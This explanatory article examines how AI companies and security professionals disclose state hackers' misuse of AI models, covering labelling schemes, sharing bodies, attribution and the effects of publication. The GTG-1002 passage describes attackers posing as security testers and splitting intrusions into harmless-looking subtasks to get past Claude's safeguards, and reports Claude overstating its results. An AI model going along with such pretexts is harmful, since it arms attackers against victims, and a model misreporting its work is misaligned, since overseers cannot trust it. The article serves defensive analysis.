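# How cybersecurity professionals view public and confidential disclosure of AI misuse by state hackers

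## Who can an AI company tell when it finds state hackers using its model?

State hackers break into computer systems for a government, as its employees or with its direction or backing. Some now use commercial AI models such as ChatGPT and Gemini for part of this work, and the companies that run the models sometimes detect it. A company that does must then decide whom to tell. Public disclosure means publishing an account that anyone can read, including the hackers. Private sharing means giving information to chosen companies, victims or sharing groups under agreed limits. Confidential reporting means telling a government body that is legally restricted in how it can use or release the information. Security professionals faced the same choice long before AI, and they have labels, membership bodies and established practices for making it.

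### What the company sees

A hacker who uses a hosted model sends every request to the company's servers, so the company can see the account, its payment method, the prompts, any uploaded files, and when the account is active, which may match the working day of one time zone. The prompts often reveal the target too. Ryan Naraine collected some early cases in SecurityWeek's *Can AI Early Warning Systems Reboot the Threat Intel Industry?* Google found Iranian government-backed hackers using Gemini to explore phishing against government and defence bodies, and North Koreans drafting cover letters to get their IT workers hired by Western companies. Microsoft found a Russian group known as Forest Blizzard researching satellite and radar technology that might be relevant to the war in Ukraine.

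An AI company may see state hackers planning an attack, whereas most defenders learn of one from traces on their own network, when the intruder is already inside. The company may also see several targets at once. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers reuse their methods against many organisations, while each organisation observes only the attack on itself. Naraine writes that the big AI platforms see more malicious signals in a day than any single security vendor sees in a year, but he gives no count, and I would not rely on the comparison.

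The company usually cannot see inside the victim's network. If a hacker asks for a script that steals passwords, the company has the script but does not know whether it ran, whether the passwords worked or what the hacker took. It learns more when hackers run the model as an agent, which issues commands itself and reads the results, but it still sees only what the hackers' tools send back. Account holders can give false names, and a group can spread its work over several providers. Naraine notes that some groups prefer open models on private servers, where no company monitors their use. Reconstructing an attack therefore tends to require both the AI company's records of the early stages and the victim's records of what followed.

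Professionals call this material threat intelligence, meaning evidence about who is attacking, how and with what infrastructure, which they gather so that others can defend themselves. An indicator of compromise (or indicator) is a trace, such as a server address or a file's digital fingerprint, that others can search for in their own systems. Indicators need to be chosen carefully. Vasan and colleagues describe automated tools that may list the fingerprint of PowerShell, a standard Windows component, as if it were the attacker's own file. A technique is a method that an attacker repeats. Techniques change more slowly than indicators because renting a new server is easier than learning to work differently. Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an attack, given with a stated level of confidence. It is often based on an overlap between the attacker's servers and those of an earlier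 campaign.

### The possible recipients

Victims have the most urgent claim to be told. A government ministry that learns it was named in a hacker's prompts can start looking for the intruder, and only the ministry can find out whether the attack succeeded.

Rival AI companies need to know because a hacker who loses an account with one provider can open another elsewhere the same day. They can search their own records for the same prompts or payment details. An account of how the hackers got round a model's safeguards is useful to them, but it is embarrassing to share with competitors. A security firm that runs detection software for thousands of customers can protect all of them with one list of server addresses. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a membership body through which organisations in one sector exchange threat intelligence, does something similar for groups such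 as banks or hospitals.

Government can compare the company's findings with secret intelligence, warn operators of critical infrastructure and prosecute. The think tank CNAS (2026) cited an attack that Anthropic had caught through its own monitoring to argue that AI companies and government must share information. The public comes last in this order because a company cannot undo publication, although publishing does reach defenders the company doesn't know about.

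A company can tell several of these groups in stages. It might tell victims on the first day, rivals and security firms within the week, and the public in a report some months later. In 2025, Anthropic shared indicators privately as well as publishing. Using several channels seems common in threat intelligence generally. When Vasan and colleagues asked 18 practitioners which channels they used, 14 selected private ones such as email, 10 selected dedicated sharing platforms, and 4 selected institutional channels such as CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These answers total more than 18, so at least some practitioners use more than one type.

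### The Traffic Light Protocol

Anyone who shares privately has to say how far the information may travel. The usual way is the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. The current version, 2.0, dates from August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels, one of which comes in a stricter variant:

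- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. Someone who hears it in a meeting may not repeat it to anyone outside that meeting, colleagues included.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets recipients pass the information on within their own organisation, to people who need to know it, and no further.
- TLP:AMBER adds the organisation's clients, again only where they need to know. FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, so the ordinary users of a chatbot would not count.
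- TLP:GREEN allows circulation within a community, but not on publicly accessible channels. Unless the sender defines the community, recipients may take it to mean the whole cybersecurity and defence community.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. It suits information with minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse.

The sender chooses the label and may add restrictions. A recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must ask the sender for explicit permission.

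These sharing restrictions depend on trust. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) warns that TLP is not legally binding and does not override legal restrictions or obligations, and FIRST does not intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information laws. A recipient who leaks a document marked RED breaks a promise and will probably receive no more of them, but the sender has no legal claim based on the label alone.

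The following case is invented. An AI company finds six accounts whose users appear to work for a foreign intelligence service. They told the model that they were security testers with their clients' permission, and had it write intrusion tools for use against a ministry, a shipbuilder and two telecoms operators. The prompts contain eleven addresses of servers that the hackers control. The company noticed the accounts because all six users pasted in the same block of instructions, with the same spelling mistake. It might label what it knows like this:

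| Information | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The victims' names | RED | The full list could damage four organisations that may not yet know of the attack. It goes to one or two named investigators. |
| The server addresses | AMBER | Security firms have to load them into their clients' defences. Wider circulation could prompt the hackers to change servers. |
| The way the hackers deceived the model | AMBER+STRICT | Rival AI companies need it to test their own models. Their clients do not, and other hackers could copy it. |
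| The detection method | RED | The hackers could correct the spelling mistake in a minute. |
| The suspected state | GREEN, later CLEAR | Defenders can use it to judge who else is at risk. The company publishes it once it is confident enough to defend the judgement. |

Each victim also needs a separate notice about itself. AMBER+STRICT suits that notice better than RED, because the person who opens it must be able to brief the colleagues who will search the network. Some of these choices are debatable. For example, a company that cared more about reach than secrecy could mark the server addresses GREEN. But GREEN allows sharing within a "community", which FIRST defines broadly enough to include all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country, and the addresses would not stay secret for long among that many people.

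If a company sends the addresses to a government agency marked AMBER, CISA's reading of that label lets a cybersecurity official pass the material to constituents, partner agencies in national security and regional governments that need to know it. A company that wants its findings to stay inside one agency has to mark them AMBER+STRICT. Even then, CISA allows the agency to use the information to protect outsiders, as long as it doesn't share the document itself outside the agency.

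### Why members tell an ISAC what they would not publish

A member of an ISAC, or an outsider such as an AI company, sends in what it has found, and the ISAC's staff pass it to the other members. Under CISA's guide, the sender's label limits how widely a message can be shared. If the sender marks a message AMBER and addresses it to the ISAC, the management body may distribute it to the whole membership, but an ordinary member may not forward it to fellow members on its own initiative. For AMBER+STRICT, even the management body needs the sender's permission, and a RED message may not be passed on. In the invented case, one AMBER message to a telecoms ISAC would give every member operator the eleven addresses without naming either victim.

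Members speak more freely in the ISAC because they know who is listening. A bank that publishes details of a break-in informs its customers, competitors, journalists and the attacker. In the ISAC, it shares them with other banks, which face the same attackers, have agreed to protect what they receive and may have something to offer in return.

The survey by Vasan and colleagues suggests that people who share threat intelligence worry most about exposing private information. Of its 18 respondents, who came from five organisations with dedicated threat intelligence teams, 17 chose this risk as one of their biggest problems in sharing. Seven chose the work of translating intelligence into different formats, and six chose compliance with regulation. Six also chose "ownership compliance", the difficulty of ensuring that recipients don't pass information on against the sender's wishes, which TLP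 is meant to regulate. The sample is tiny, the respondents picked from a short list, and the questions covered threat intelligence in general, not AI misuse. Still, 17 out of 18 is a large enough majority to take seriously, and an AI company has even more reason to worry about exposure because its evidence consists of customers' conversations.

Removing private information from a report takes skill. The analyst must delete the names of victims' servers but keep the names of attackers' servers, and the two look alike. If the analyst removes too much, nobody can act on the report.

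### The channels for AI

AI companies can tell rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025, the Forum arranged for its member companies to exchange information privately about threats and vulnerabilities. This channel suits the "how they deceived the model" row of the table well, but it doesn't help a shipbuilder, which is not a member.

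An ISAC for AI would reach further, and the White House called for one in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, and would probably let AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert businesses. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the project had no timeline. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he described it as "a pre-decisional memo right now". The center does not appear to have launched since.

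Andersen said the government wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need to build a parallel group later. The information technology sector's ISAC had a different worry about duplication, and its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using the centres that already exist. That argument has some force for state hacking, since the victims are telecoms operators and ministries, which already belong to sharing groups or can join them. But the existing centres lack a natural place for AI companies to exchange information about misuse. CISA (2025) offers a looser arrangement, a playbook of voluntary procedures for sharing information on AI security with government and industry partners.

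On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations around the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed another scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) lists its draft principles, which include confidential reporting of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and governance that no single vendor can control. Muncaster quotes two practitioners who welcomed the proposal. One of them, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, said that reports of near misses would be the most valuable, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails "never gets published".

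Krell was talking about AI agents that misbehave, and the proposal is mostly about them too. State hackers who deliberately misuse a model that works as intended are a different problem. SAFE might still handle the part of such a case that involves failed safeguards, but its backers have not designed it to track hostile governments.

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the White House announced in July 2026, has a similar limit. President Trump ordered its creation in June through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It gives the clearinghouse no task concerning the misuse of models. *US Launching AI and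 Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, likewise describes a group for sharing information about vulnerabilities. The White House used broader language in its announcement, which Inside Privacy quotes as promising defenders "threat and remediation information". That phrase could be read to include indicators.

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, as part of the Treasury and already operating at launch. But the administration had not said who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The missing detail on data protection matters more to a company that holds a list of victims. In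 *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

In October Trump added a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA had no visible part in it. A month later, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with operators without CISA. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), EconoTimes'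 summary of a Reuters story. Those reports would give the government evidence from victims. At least one AI company has also promised to share evidence. SC Media, relaying Nextgov, reported in July that Anthropic had committed to giving federal officials advance access to its threat-intelligence reports.

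## What do security professionals expect a public report to contain?

Security firms have published reports on state hackers for many years, and readers have come to expect certain information in them. In November 2025 an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn listed what they expect in a post that The Stack quoted, including the domain names and file fingerprints from an attack, the dates and origins of phishing emails, the attackers' tools, and advice for defenders. A report typically also matches the attackers' techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The main purpose, djnn wrote, is to help other organisations find the same attack on their own networks.

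Microsoft (2026) published a report of this kind on 31 July, about Russian hackers who had taken over hotel Wi-Fi networks to infect guests' computers. It explains how each piece of malware works and lists twelve indicators (four domain names, six server addresses and two file fingerprints), with the date Microsoft first saw each one. It also includes ready-made searches, so a company can check whether a travelling employee's laptop contacted one of those servers.

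### The GTG-1002 report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) contains almost none of what security professionals expect. Anthropic detected the hackers in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, and published its account on 13 November. It called the hackers GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it catches misusing AI.

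The hackers told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They had built a framework that split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate in isolation and assigned them to several instances of the model. A person chose the target. The model scanned it, looked for weaknesses and wrote the code to exploit them, and a person approved each serious step, such as breaking in or taking data. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

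The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Some press accounts confused the two figures. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by wrongly stating that the hackers breached at least 30. In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, the founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, put the success rate at 10 to 17 percent. He pointed out that this could reflect either good defences or a weak method, and the report doesn't contain enough detail to tell which. Bell also quoted a speed of "thousands of requests per second". The version of the report that Anthropic now hosts gives several operations per second, and outsiders had no data to check either number.

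### Objections and replies

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher in Britain, wrote the day after publication that the report had no indicators and nothing to act on. He said the techniques were off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. A consultant who posts as Kostas T rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often humans had to intervene. She wrote that without those details, defenders would find it harder to learn from the attack and anticipate the next one.

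Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded to the complaint about indicators in an interview with CyberScoop. He said Anthropic had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the general public. He also said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and that a person reviewed the model's list of a target's systems before the attack went any further. He thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten without the model.

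His answer on indicators should satisfy customers of the large security firms, whose software protects them automatically, and the victims that Anthropic knew about and notified. But it leaves out a university or small manufacturer that has no agreement with Anthropic and no supplier that has one, as well as any victim that Anthropic never noticed, perhaps because the hackers used another company's model to attack it. Independent researchers like Beaumont could not compare the hackers' servers with those from other attacks, so they had to trust the report without checking it themselves.

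The protection these outsiders lost is harder to estimate. GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, so server addresses would have been more useful than file fingerprints, which would have set off many false alarms.

Private sharing does not meet Easterly's request at all, because she wanted the whole profession to learn how such an attack works. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the prompts, which other hackers could copy. Its reason for not publishing the number of times a human had to step in is less clear.

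Some critics suspected that the report was advertising or lobbying. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, which published open models, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's chief information security officer had claimed that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code, then backtracked after a researcher showed that the model had apparently invented its example.

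*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, is the fullest defence of these reports. Forrester granted that the reports are marketing, meant to reassure customers that the AI company caught and stopped the hackers. But it argued that only the AI companies can see this kind of misuse, and that security teams who dismiss the reports as hype will be unprepared. It also found it odd to hold AI companies to the standards of the top security firms, since those firms rarely discuss attacks on themselves.

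This is a good argument for publishing something, though it does not address the complaint about what Anthropic left out. Forrester recommends using the reports to brief boards, win budget and plan test attacks on a company's own AI systems, but an analyst searching a network for signs of an attack needs indicators. An AI company that employs a threat intelligence team and accuses a foreign government of espionage is doing a security firm's job, so readers can fairly hold its report to the same standard.

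### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released on 10 September 2026, came much closer to the usual form, and several of its hacking cases include indicators. An Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO mentions snippets of malicious code and prompts, both of which Easterly had asked for.

The main espionage case concerns a Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole the software development kit for a vision system from one drone maker and spent several days taking it apart. The hackers also used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic described what the AI did at each stage of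 the operation, from drawing up target lists to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts "largely" applauded the report, particularly its indicators and depth of analysis. The only expert he quotes is David Agranovich of Google, who worried that unfair headlines would discourage companies from publishing. The evidence of a warm reception is therefore weak, though the reported praise matches what critics had demanded in 2025.

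Martin also noticed that Anthropic had still not said how much misuse it detects overall. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether GTG-20006 was one of three such groups or one of three hundred, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel and wrote that they were not typical. Anthropic has released a partial figure in a separate study of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. But one group can hold many accounts, and a count of bans doesn't show how many hackers the company missed.

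### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) described misuse of ChatGPT in some detail, but OpenAI shared the indicators only with industry partners. The report covered a set of accounts used to help write phishing emails and malware, and linked them to a group that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking under their own names. At least one email address used to open an account was reportedly also used to send phishing messages. OpenAI sorted the misuse into standard categories and said its model had given the hackers no new capabilities. It acknowledged that it could not confirm whether they had gone on to automate their phishing.

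In this case the public could get indicators from Volexity, which published some in its own report that month. Volexity had seen the attacks but, unlike OpenAI, did not have the prompts, so it had to infer the hackers' use of a language model from their nonsensical decisions, their pace and the variety of their campaigns.

Several of OpenAI's 2026 reports deal with propaganda and fraud. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, the February report that Martin compared unfavourably with Anthropic's, covers a fake dating agency and a content farm with links to Russia. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers invented journalists and a sham think tank. Martin's comparison is a little unfair, because a fake dating agency leaves fewer traces for network defenders to search for.

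Google has an advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI because it can see both how attackers use its AI and what happens to their victims. It owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims, while Anthropic and OpenAI have no equivalent and depend on others for that information. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a regular series, with editions in February, May and November. The May edition combines activity seen on Gemini with the group's own research and Mandiant's work, and the November edition also covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools. The editions start from trends across many hacking groups, whereas Anthropic's reports follow single groups at length.

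### How analysts decide who did it

Naming the government behind an attack takes more evidence than describing the attack, and naming the wrong one can mislead defenders about who is at risk or start a diplomatic dispute. Analysts usually reach an attribution in stages.

Security professionals begin by grouping activity that appears to come from the same people because it shares servers, malware or habits. When hackers use several models, each AI company gets "just a glimpse", as Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Public reports can help companies connect what each has seen. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI thanked Anthropic for a detailed public report that had allowed OpenAI to connect a propaganda operation to people it had banned the year before. In the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic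 described the hackers' framework but not how it had linked the accounts. For GTG-20006, it published the malware's names and an operator's handle, "JackPoterz", which other companies can look for in their own records.

Analysts next compare the new group with known ones, and one shared technique is not enough to establish a match. The hackers in Microsoft's hotel case redirected internet traffic in much the same way as Forest Blizzard, the Russian group that had earlier researched satellites and radar. Microsoft nevertheless concluded that they belonged to a different Russian group, Midnight Blizzard. Their victims were similar to that group's, and they approached them through messaging apps and extracted email by the same method. They also used one of Midnight Blizzard's favourite tricks, persuading a victim to enter the hackers' code on a genuine Microsoft sign-in page.

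Anthropic did not match GTG-1002 to any named group. Klein said that its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, without saying which ones. Anthropic wrote that its attribution of GTG-20006 was consistent with public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, and it cited Microsoft's hotel investigation. Readers can check part of this match, because both companies describe hijacked hotel Wi-Fi, fake update messages, malware that stops the victim's security software from updating, and a component whose name includes "CloudSync".

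Security professionals also look for a link to a state. The American and British governments had already attributed Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, but Anthropic had to make the link for GTG-1002 itself. Klein told CyberScoop that the targets were what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He had further evidence that he could not divulge. Anyone in the same time zone could work those hours. The holiday narrows this to people in China or with ties to it, but a private Chinese company would keep the same calendar. The public case for a government sponsor therefore depends on the choice of targets and on an overlap in infrastructure that Anthropic has not described.

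Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was puzzled that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. Her explanation now looks less persuasive, because Midnight Blizzard, which conducts long-term secret espionage, took the same risk with Claude.

Analysts also state how confident they are. "High confidence" means the evidence is strong, but the judgment could still be wrong. Anthropic's announcement about GTG-1002 used the phrase (Fortune, 2025), but the full report gives no confidence level. The report on GTG-20006 gives none either. It uses "consistent with", which is weaker than "high confidence", even though the public evidence is much better than it was for GTG-1002.

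OpenAI's wording has varied too. The company said in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it could not establish exactly which institution one set of operators belonged to. Three months later, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI blamed people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI for part of a campaign to copy its models, but offered no hard evidence.

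Finally, analysts look for outside confirmation. Less than a day after the GTG-1002 report appeared, Bell wrote that he hoped to see indicators that independent researchers could analyse, statements from victims, agreement from a government agency, and validation by another security firm. None of this was public yet, but he added that its absence did not make the attribution wrong.

GTG-20006 did better on this test. Microsoft published its findings six weeks before Anthropic, and the security firm ReliaQuest had reported part of the hotel activity in July. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation, and the companies may have relied on some of the same evidence. But Microsoft also had malware samples and its own records of the attacks.

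### Why skill is no longer a reliable clue

Otto (2026) explains in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that for decades investigators took a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state and a crude one as the work of amateurs or petty criminals. They reasoned that custom malware and undiscovered software flaws required months of work by skilled specialists, which few organisations except governments would pay for. Anthropic now says that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal", because a model can supply much of the labour.

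Anthropic's cases support the claim that its models are powerful, though the company has a commercial interest in making them sound that way. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

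A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. It targeted roughly fifty organisations, scouted foreign government networks and found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in one month. Investigators would once have taken that output as a strong sign that a state was involved, but two of the operators were undergraduates in Hunan, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group collected material on foreign militaries that would interest a government, but Anthropic says its hands-on intrusions concentrated on victims inside China. The operators could be contractors, recruits in training or ambitious students, and their technical skill does not show which.

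The change also weakens part of the 2025 attribution, in which Anthropic called GTG-1002 "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated" and compared the scale of its operation to that of a state campaign. If one operator with a model can do the work of ten people, the scale of an operation is poor evidence of a large staff.

Anthropic has proposed orchestration, meaning how well hackers organise AI agents to work together, as a better way to separate high-risk users from low-risk ones. Orchestration may well indicate how dangerous a group is, but it cannot identify the group's employer, since the Hunan group also ran swarms of agents.

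Hackers can also steal other customers' access keys, so that the AI company's records point to the keys' legitimate owners. The activist used only stolen keys for a month. In such cases, investigators have to rely more on evidence that a model cannot supply, such as who rented the servers and who received the stolen data. Anthropic saw signs that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams, which suggests a larger organisation, but showing who those teams worked for would require evidence from outside Anthropic's records.

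## Does publication help the hackers, and do the rules for software flaws carry over?

The main security argument against publishing is that hackers read the reports too. They can learn which of their servers defenders know about, how the AI company noticed them and what they need to change. In the invented case of the six accounts, if the company published the addresses of the eleven servers, the hackers would abandon them. If the hackers had fifteen servers, they could guess that the other four were safe. If the company published the spelling mistake, it would lose its best way of finding the same people again.

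Before intelligence agencies and military planners act on what they know, they weigh what the action would achieve, such as protecting a victim, against what they would no longer be able to see once the other side changed its behaviour. Security firms make the same judgement before they publish. An AI company also has to make it earlier, when it decides whether to close an account.

### Watching an account or closing it

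A company that leaves the hackers' account open may identify more of their victims, servers and other accounts. Investigators of ordinary break-ins sometimes wait too, because an intruder who loses one way in may switch to another they haven't found. But an AI company that waits lets the hackers keep using its product in the attack. It could keep the account open and have the model refuse the dangerous requests, though the hackers might notice and go elsewhere. Waiting is easiest to defend while the hackers are still doing research. Once the model is running commands inside a victim's network, the hackers could steal the victim's data while the company watches.

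Closing the account already warns the hackers, so publication does harm only if it adds to that warning. A ban shows them that the company objected to something, but they may not know whether a person or an automated filter caught them, whether the company linked the account to their others, or whether it shared their server addresses with anyone. A detailed report can reveal all of this. It also reaches other groups, and any members of the same group whose accounts the company missed.

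The extra warning matters less when it comes late. Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report about seven weeks after its investigation ended, which gave the hackers plenty of time to replace their servers.

### How hackers reacted to earlier reports

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant accused a unit of the Chinese army of stealing data from at least 141 organisations. It called the group APT1, from "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled hackers who stay in a network for a long time. It also released more than 3,000 indicators. Mandiant had traditionally kept such findings private, and Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"* reprints its reasons for publishing these. Mandiant expected publication to dramatically shorten the life of some indicators and make the group harder to track, but it wanted to prepare defenders and hoped to raise the group's costs,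 at least temporarily.

On the morning after the release, the hackers changed the registration details of their domain names, removed tools from victims' networks and planted new backdoors (hidden ways back in), according to *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World*, a set of Mandiant slides (Essner, 2014). A victim that searched for the published files a week later could have found nothing while the hackers still had access.

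Mandiant saw the group return to normal activity 153 days after the report. Part of the quiet period followed the Chinese New Year holiday, but Mandiant compared it with the previous three years and concluded that the hackers had returned later than usual, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014). Their targets and techniques stayed the same. SecurityWeek reported at the time that another security firm, Cyber Squared, had found the same tactics in use two months after the report.

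Mandiant's accounts of the other Chinese groups conflict. In SecurityWeek's *China’s APT1 Changing Tactics, Rebuilding*, the firm says it had observed no significant changes in their operations, but Essner says they all reacted together.

The hackers changed only what Mandiant had disclosed, and the indicators Mandiant held back kept working. This is the most useful finding for an AI company, because it means the company can publish some of what it knows and use the rest to keep tracking a group, as long as the published part does not reveal how it found the rest.

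Students at Columbia University compared APT1 with seven other groups, six of them linked to states, in Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020). They built a timeline of attacks and disclosures for each group and then interviewed experts who tracked them. Public disclosures often caused short-term trouble but generally failed to stop a group or disrupt it for long:

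- APT10, a Chinese group, paused for eight to ten weeks after a 2017 report that the security team at PwC had coordinated with affected companies.
- APT34, an Iranian group, also stopped for eight to ten weeks, after a large leak exposed its tools and linked members to their online identities.
- APT28, a Russian group, stopped for about three months after a US indictment in 2018.
- APT33 in Iran and APT38 in North Korea carried on.

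Both Chinese groups disappeared after the US Department of Justice indicted some of their members, although the students thought the remaining hackers had probably moved to other units. The students had only public information about what the groups did between disclosures, so they could not always tell a reaction from a coincidence. They also left out disclosures that contained only domain names, server addresses or file fingerprints, because they assumed these did the hackers too little harm.

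APT29 reacted least. It is also known as Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that Anthropic and Microsoft linked to the hotel attacks. When Kaspersky exposed it in 2014, it rebuilt its malware within 26 days without halting its campaigns. It sometimes left taunting messages for investigators, and it used news of its own exposure as bait in phishing emails.

These results weaken the case for publishing reports to disrupt hackers, but they also weaken the argument against tipping hackers off. Hackers who ignore a report lose little time and defenders can still track them, while rebuilding everything sets hackers back weeks and means defenders have to find them again.

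A more recent case shows both effects. In May 2025 Google exposed malware used by COLDRIVER, a Russian state group that spies on NGOs, policy advisers and dissidents. *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (Shields, 2025) reports that the group began using new malware five days later and that Google never saw the old malware again. The first replacement backdoor looked like a stopgap. It needed a full installation of Python on the victim's computer, which was likely to raise suspicion, and Google saw it only twice before the group replaced it with a better one. The hackers then attacked more aggressively, but they also simplified part of their malware, which made them easier to track. Google could still see them because it provides the email accounts and browsers that many of their targets use, whereas an AI company may be unable to observe a group after closing its accounts.

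Exposure may be losing its effect on hacking groups. Kurt Baumgartner of Kaspersky told Security Affairs that groups used to shut down their infrastructure right after a report and sometimes vanished for years. Saher Naumaan of BAE Systems said in Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* that disclosure had less impact than it once did, which she linked to a shift from major reports to quick posts on social media. She still saw a benefit, because exposed groups have to spend money on new servers and tools.

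### When the hackers are on your own side

Publication can also expose counterterrorism operations. In March 2018 the Russian security firm Kaspersky published a report on Slingshot, malware that had spread through hacked routers in Africa and the Middle East for at least six years. The report did not name a government. Eleven days later, CyberScoop's *Kaspersky’s ‘Slingshot’ report burned an ISIS-focused intelligence operation* quoted current and former US intelligence officials who said Slingshot was an American military operation against ISIS and al-Qaeda, whose members used infected computers in internet cafés. A former official said the military had probably already abandoned some of the servers, because the standard procedure was to "kill it all with fire once you get caught".

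These officials were all anonymous, and the US government was fighting Kaspersky in court at the time. Still, their account of the procedure is plausible, and it suggests that publication can end an operation that depends on secrecy. Eugene Kaspersky, the firm's chief executive, defended the report. "We see it’s a fish, and we have to catch it," he said, according to CyberScoop. Several American researchers also told CyberScoop that a security firm naturally tries to stop attacks on its customers.

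An AI company could face the same problem if an allied agency used its model under a false name. The company would have the prompts, which reveal more about intent than malware does, but an agency that wanted to hide could lie in them. Asking its own government before publication would reduce the company's risk of exposing a friendly operation, but it would also let officials ask the company to stay silent about an operation that is harming its customers.

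### Which details are safe to publish

Old server addresses are probably safer to publish than they seem. Avgetidis, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2025), in *From Concealment to Exposure*, studied the domain names of 405 hacking groups, many of them state-backed, over about a decade. They found that by the day of the first public report, the domains had stopped pointing to 73.6 percent of the server addresses used in the attacks. Publishing those addresses does defenders little harm, and it lets organisations search old records for signs of an attack. The researchers advise organisations at particular risk to keep network logs for 19 to 25 months so they can run these searches.

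The figure may be lower for an AI company, which can see a new server in a prompt on the day the hackers set it up. If the company publishes quickly, more of the addresses it lists will still be live. It can deal with this by sending live addresses to victims and security firms first and publishing them after the victims have had time to search for them.

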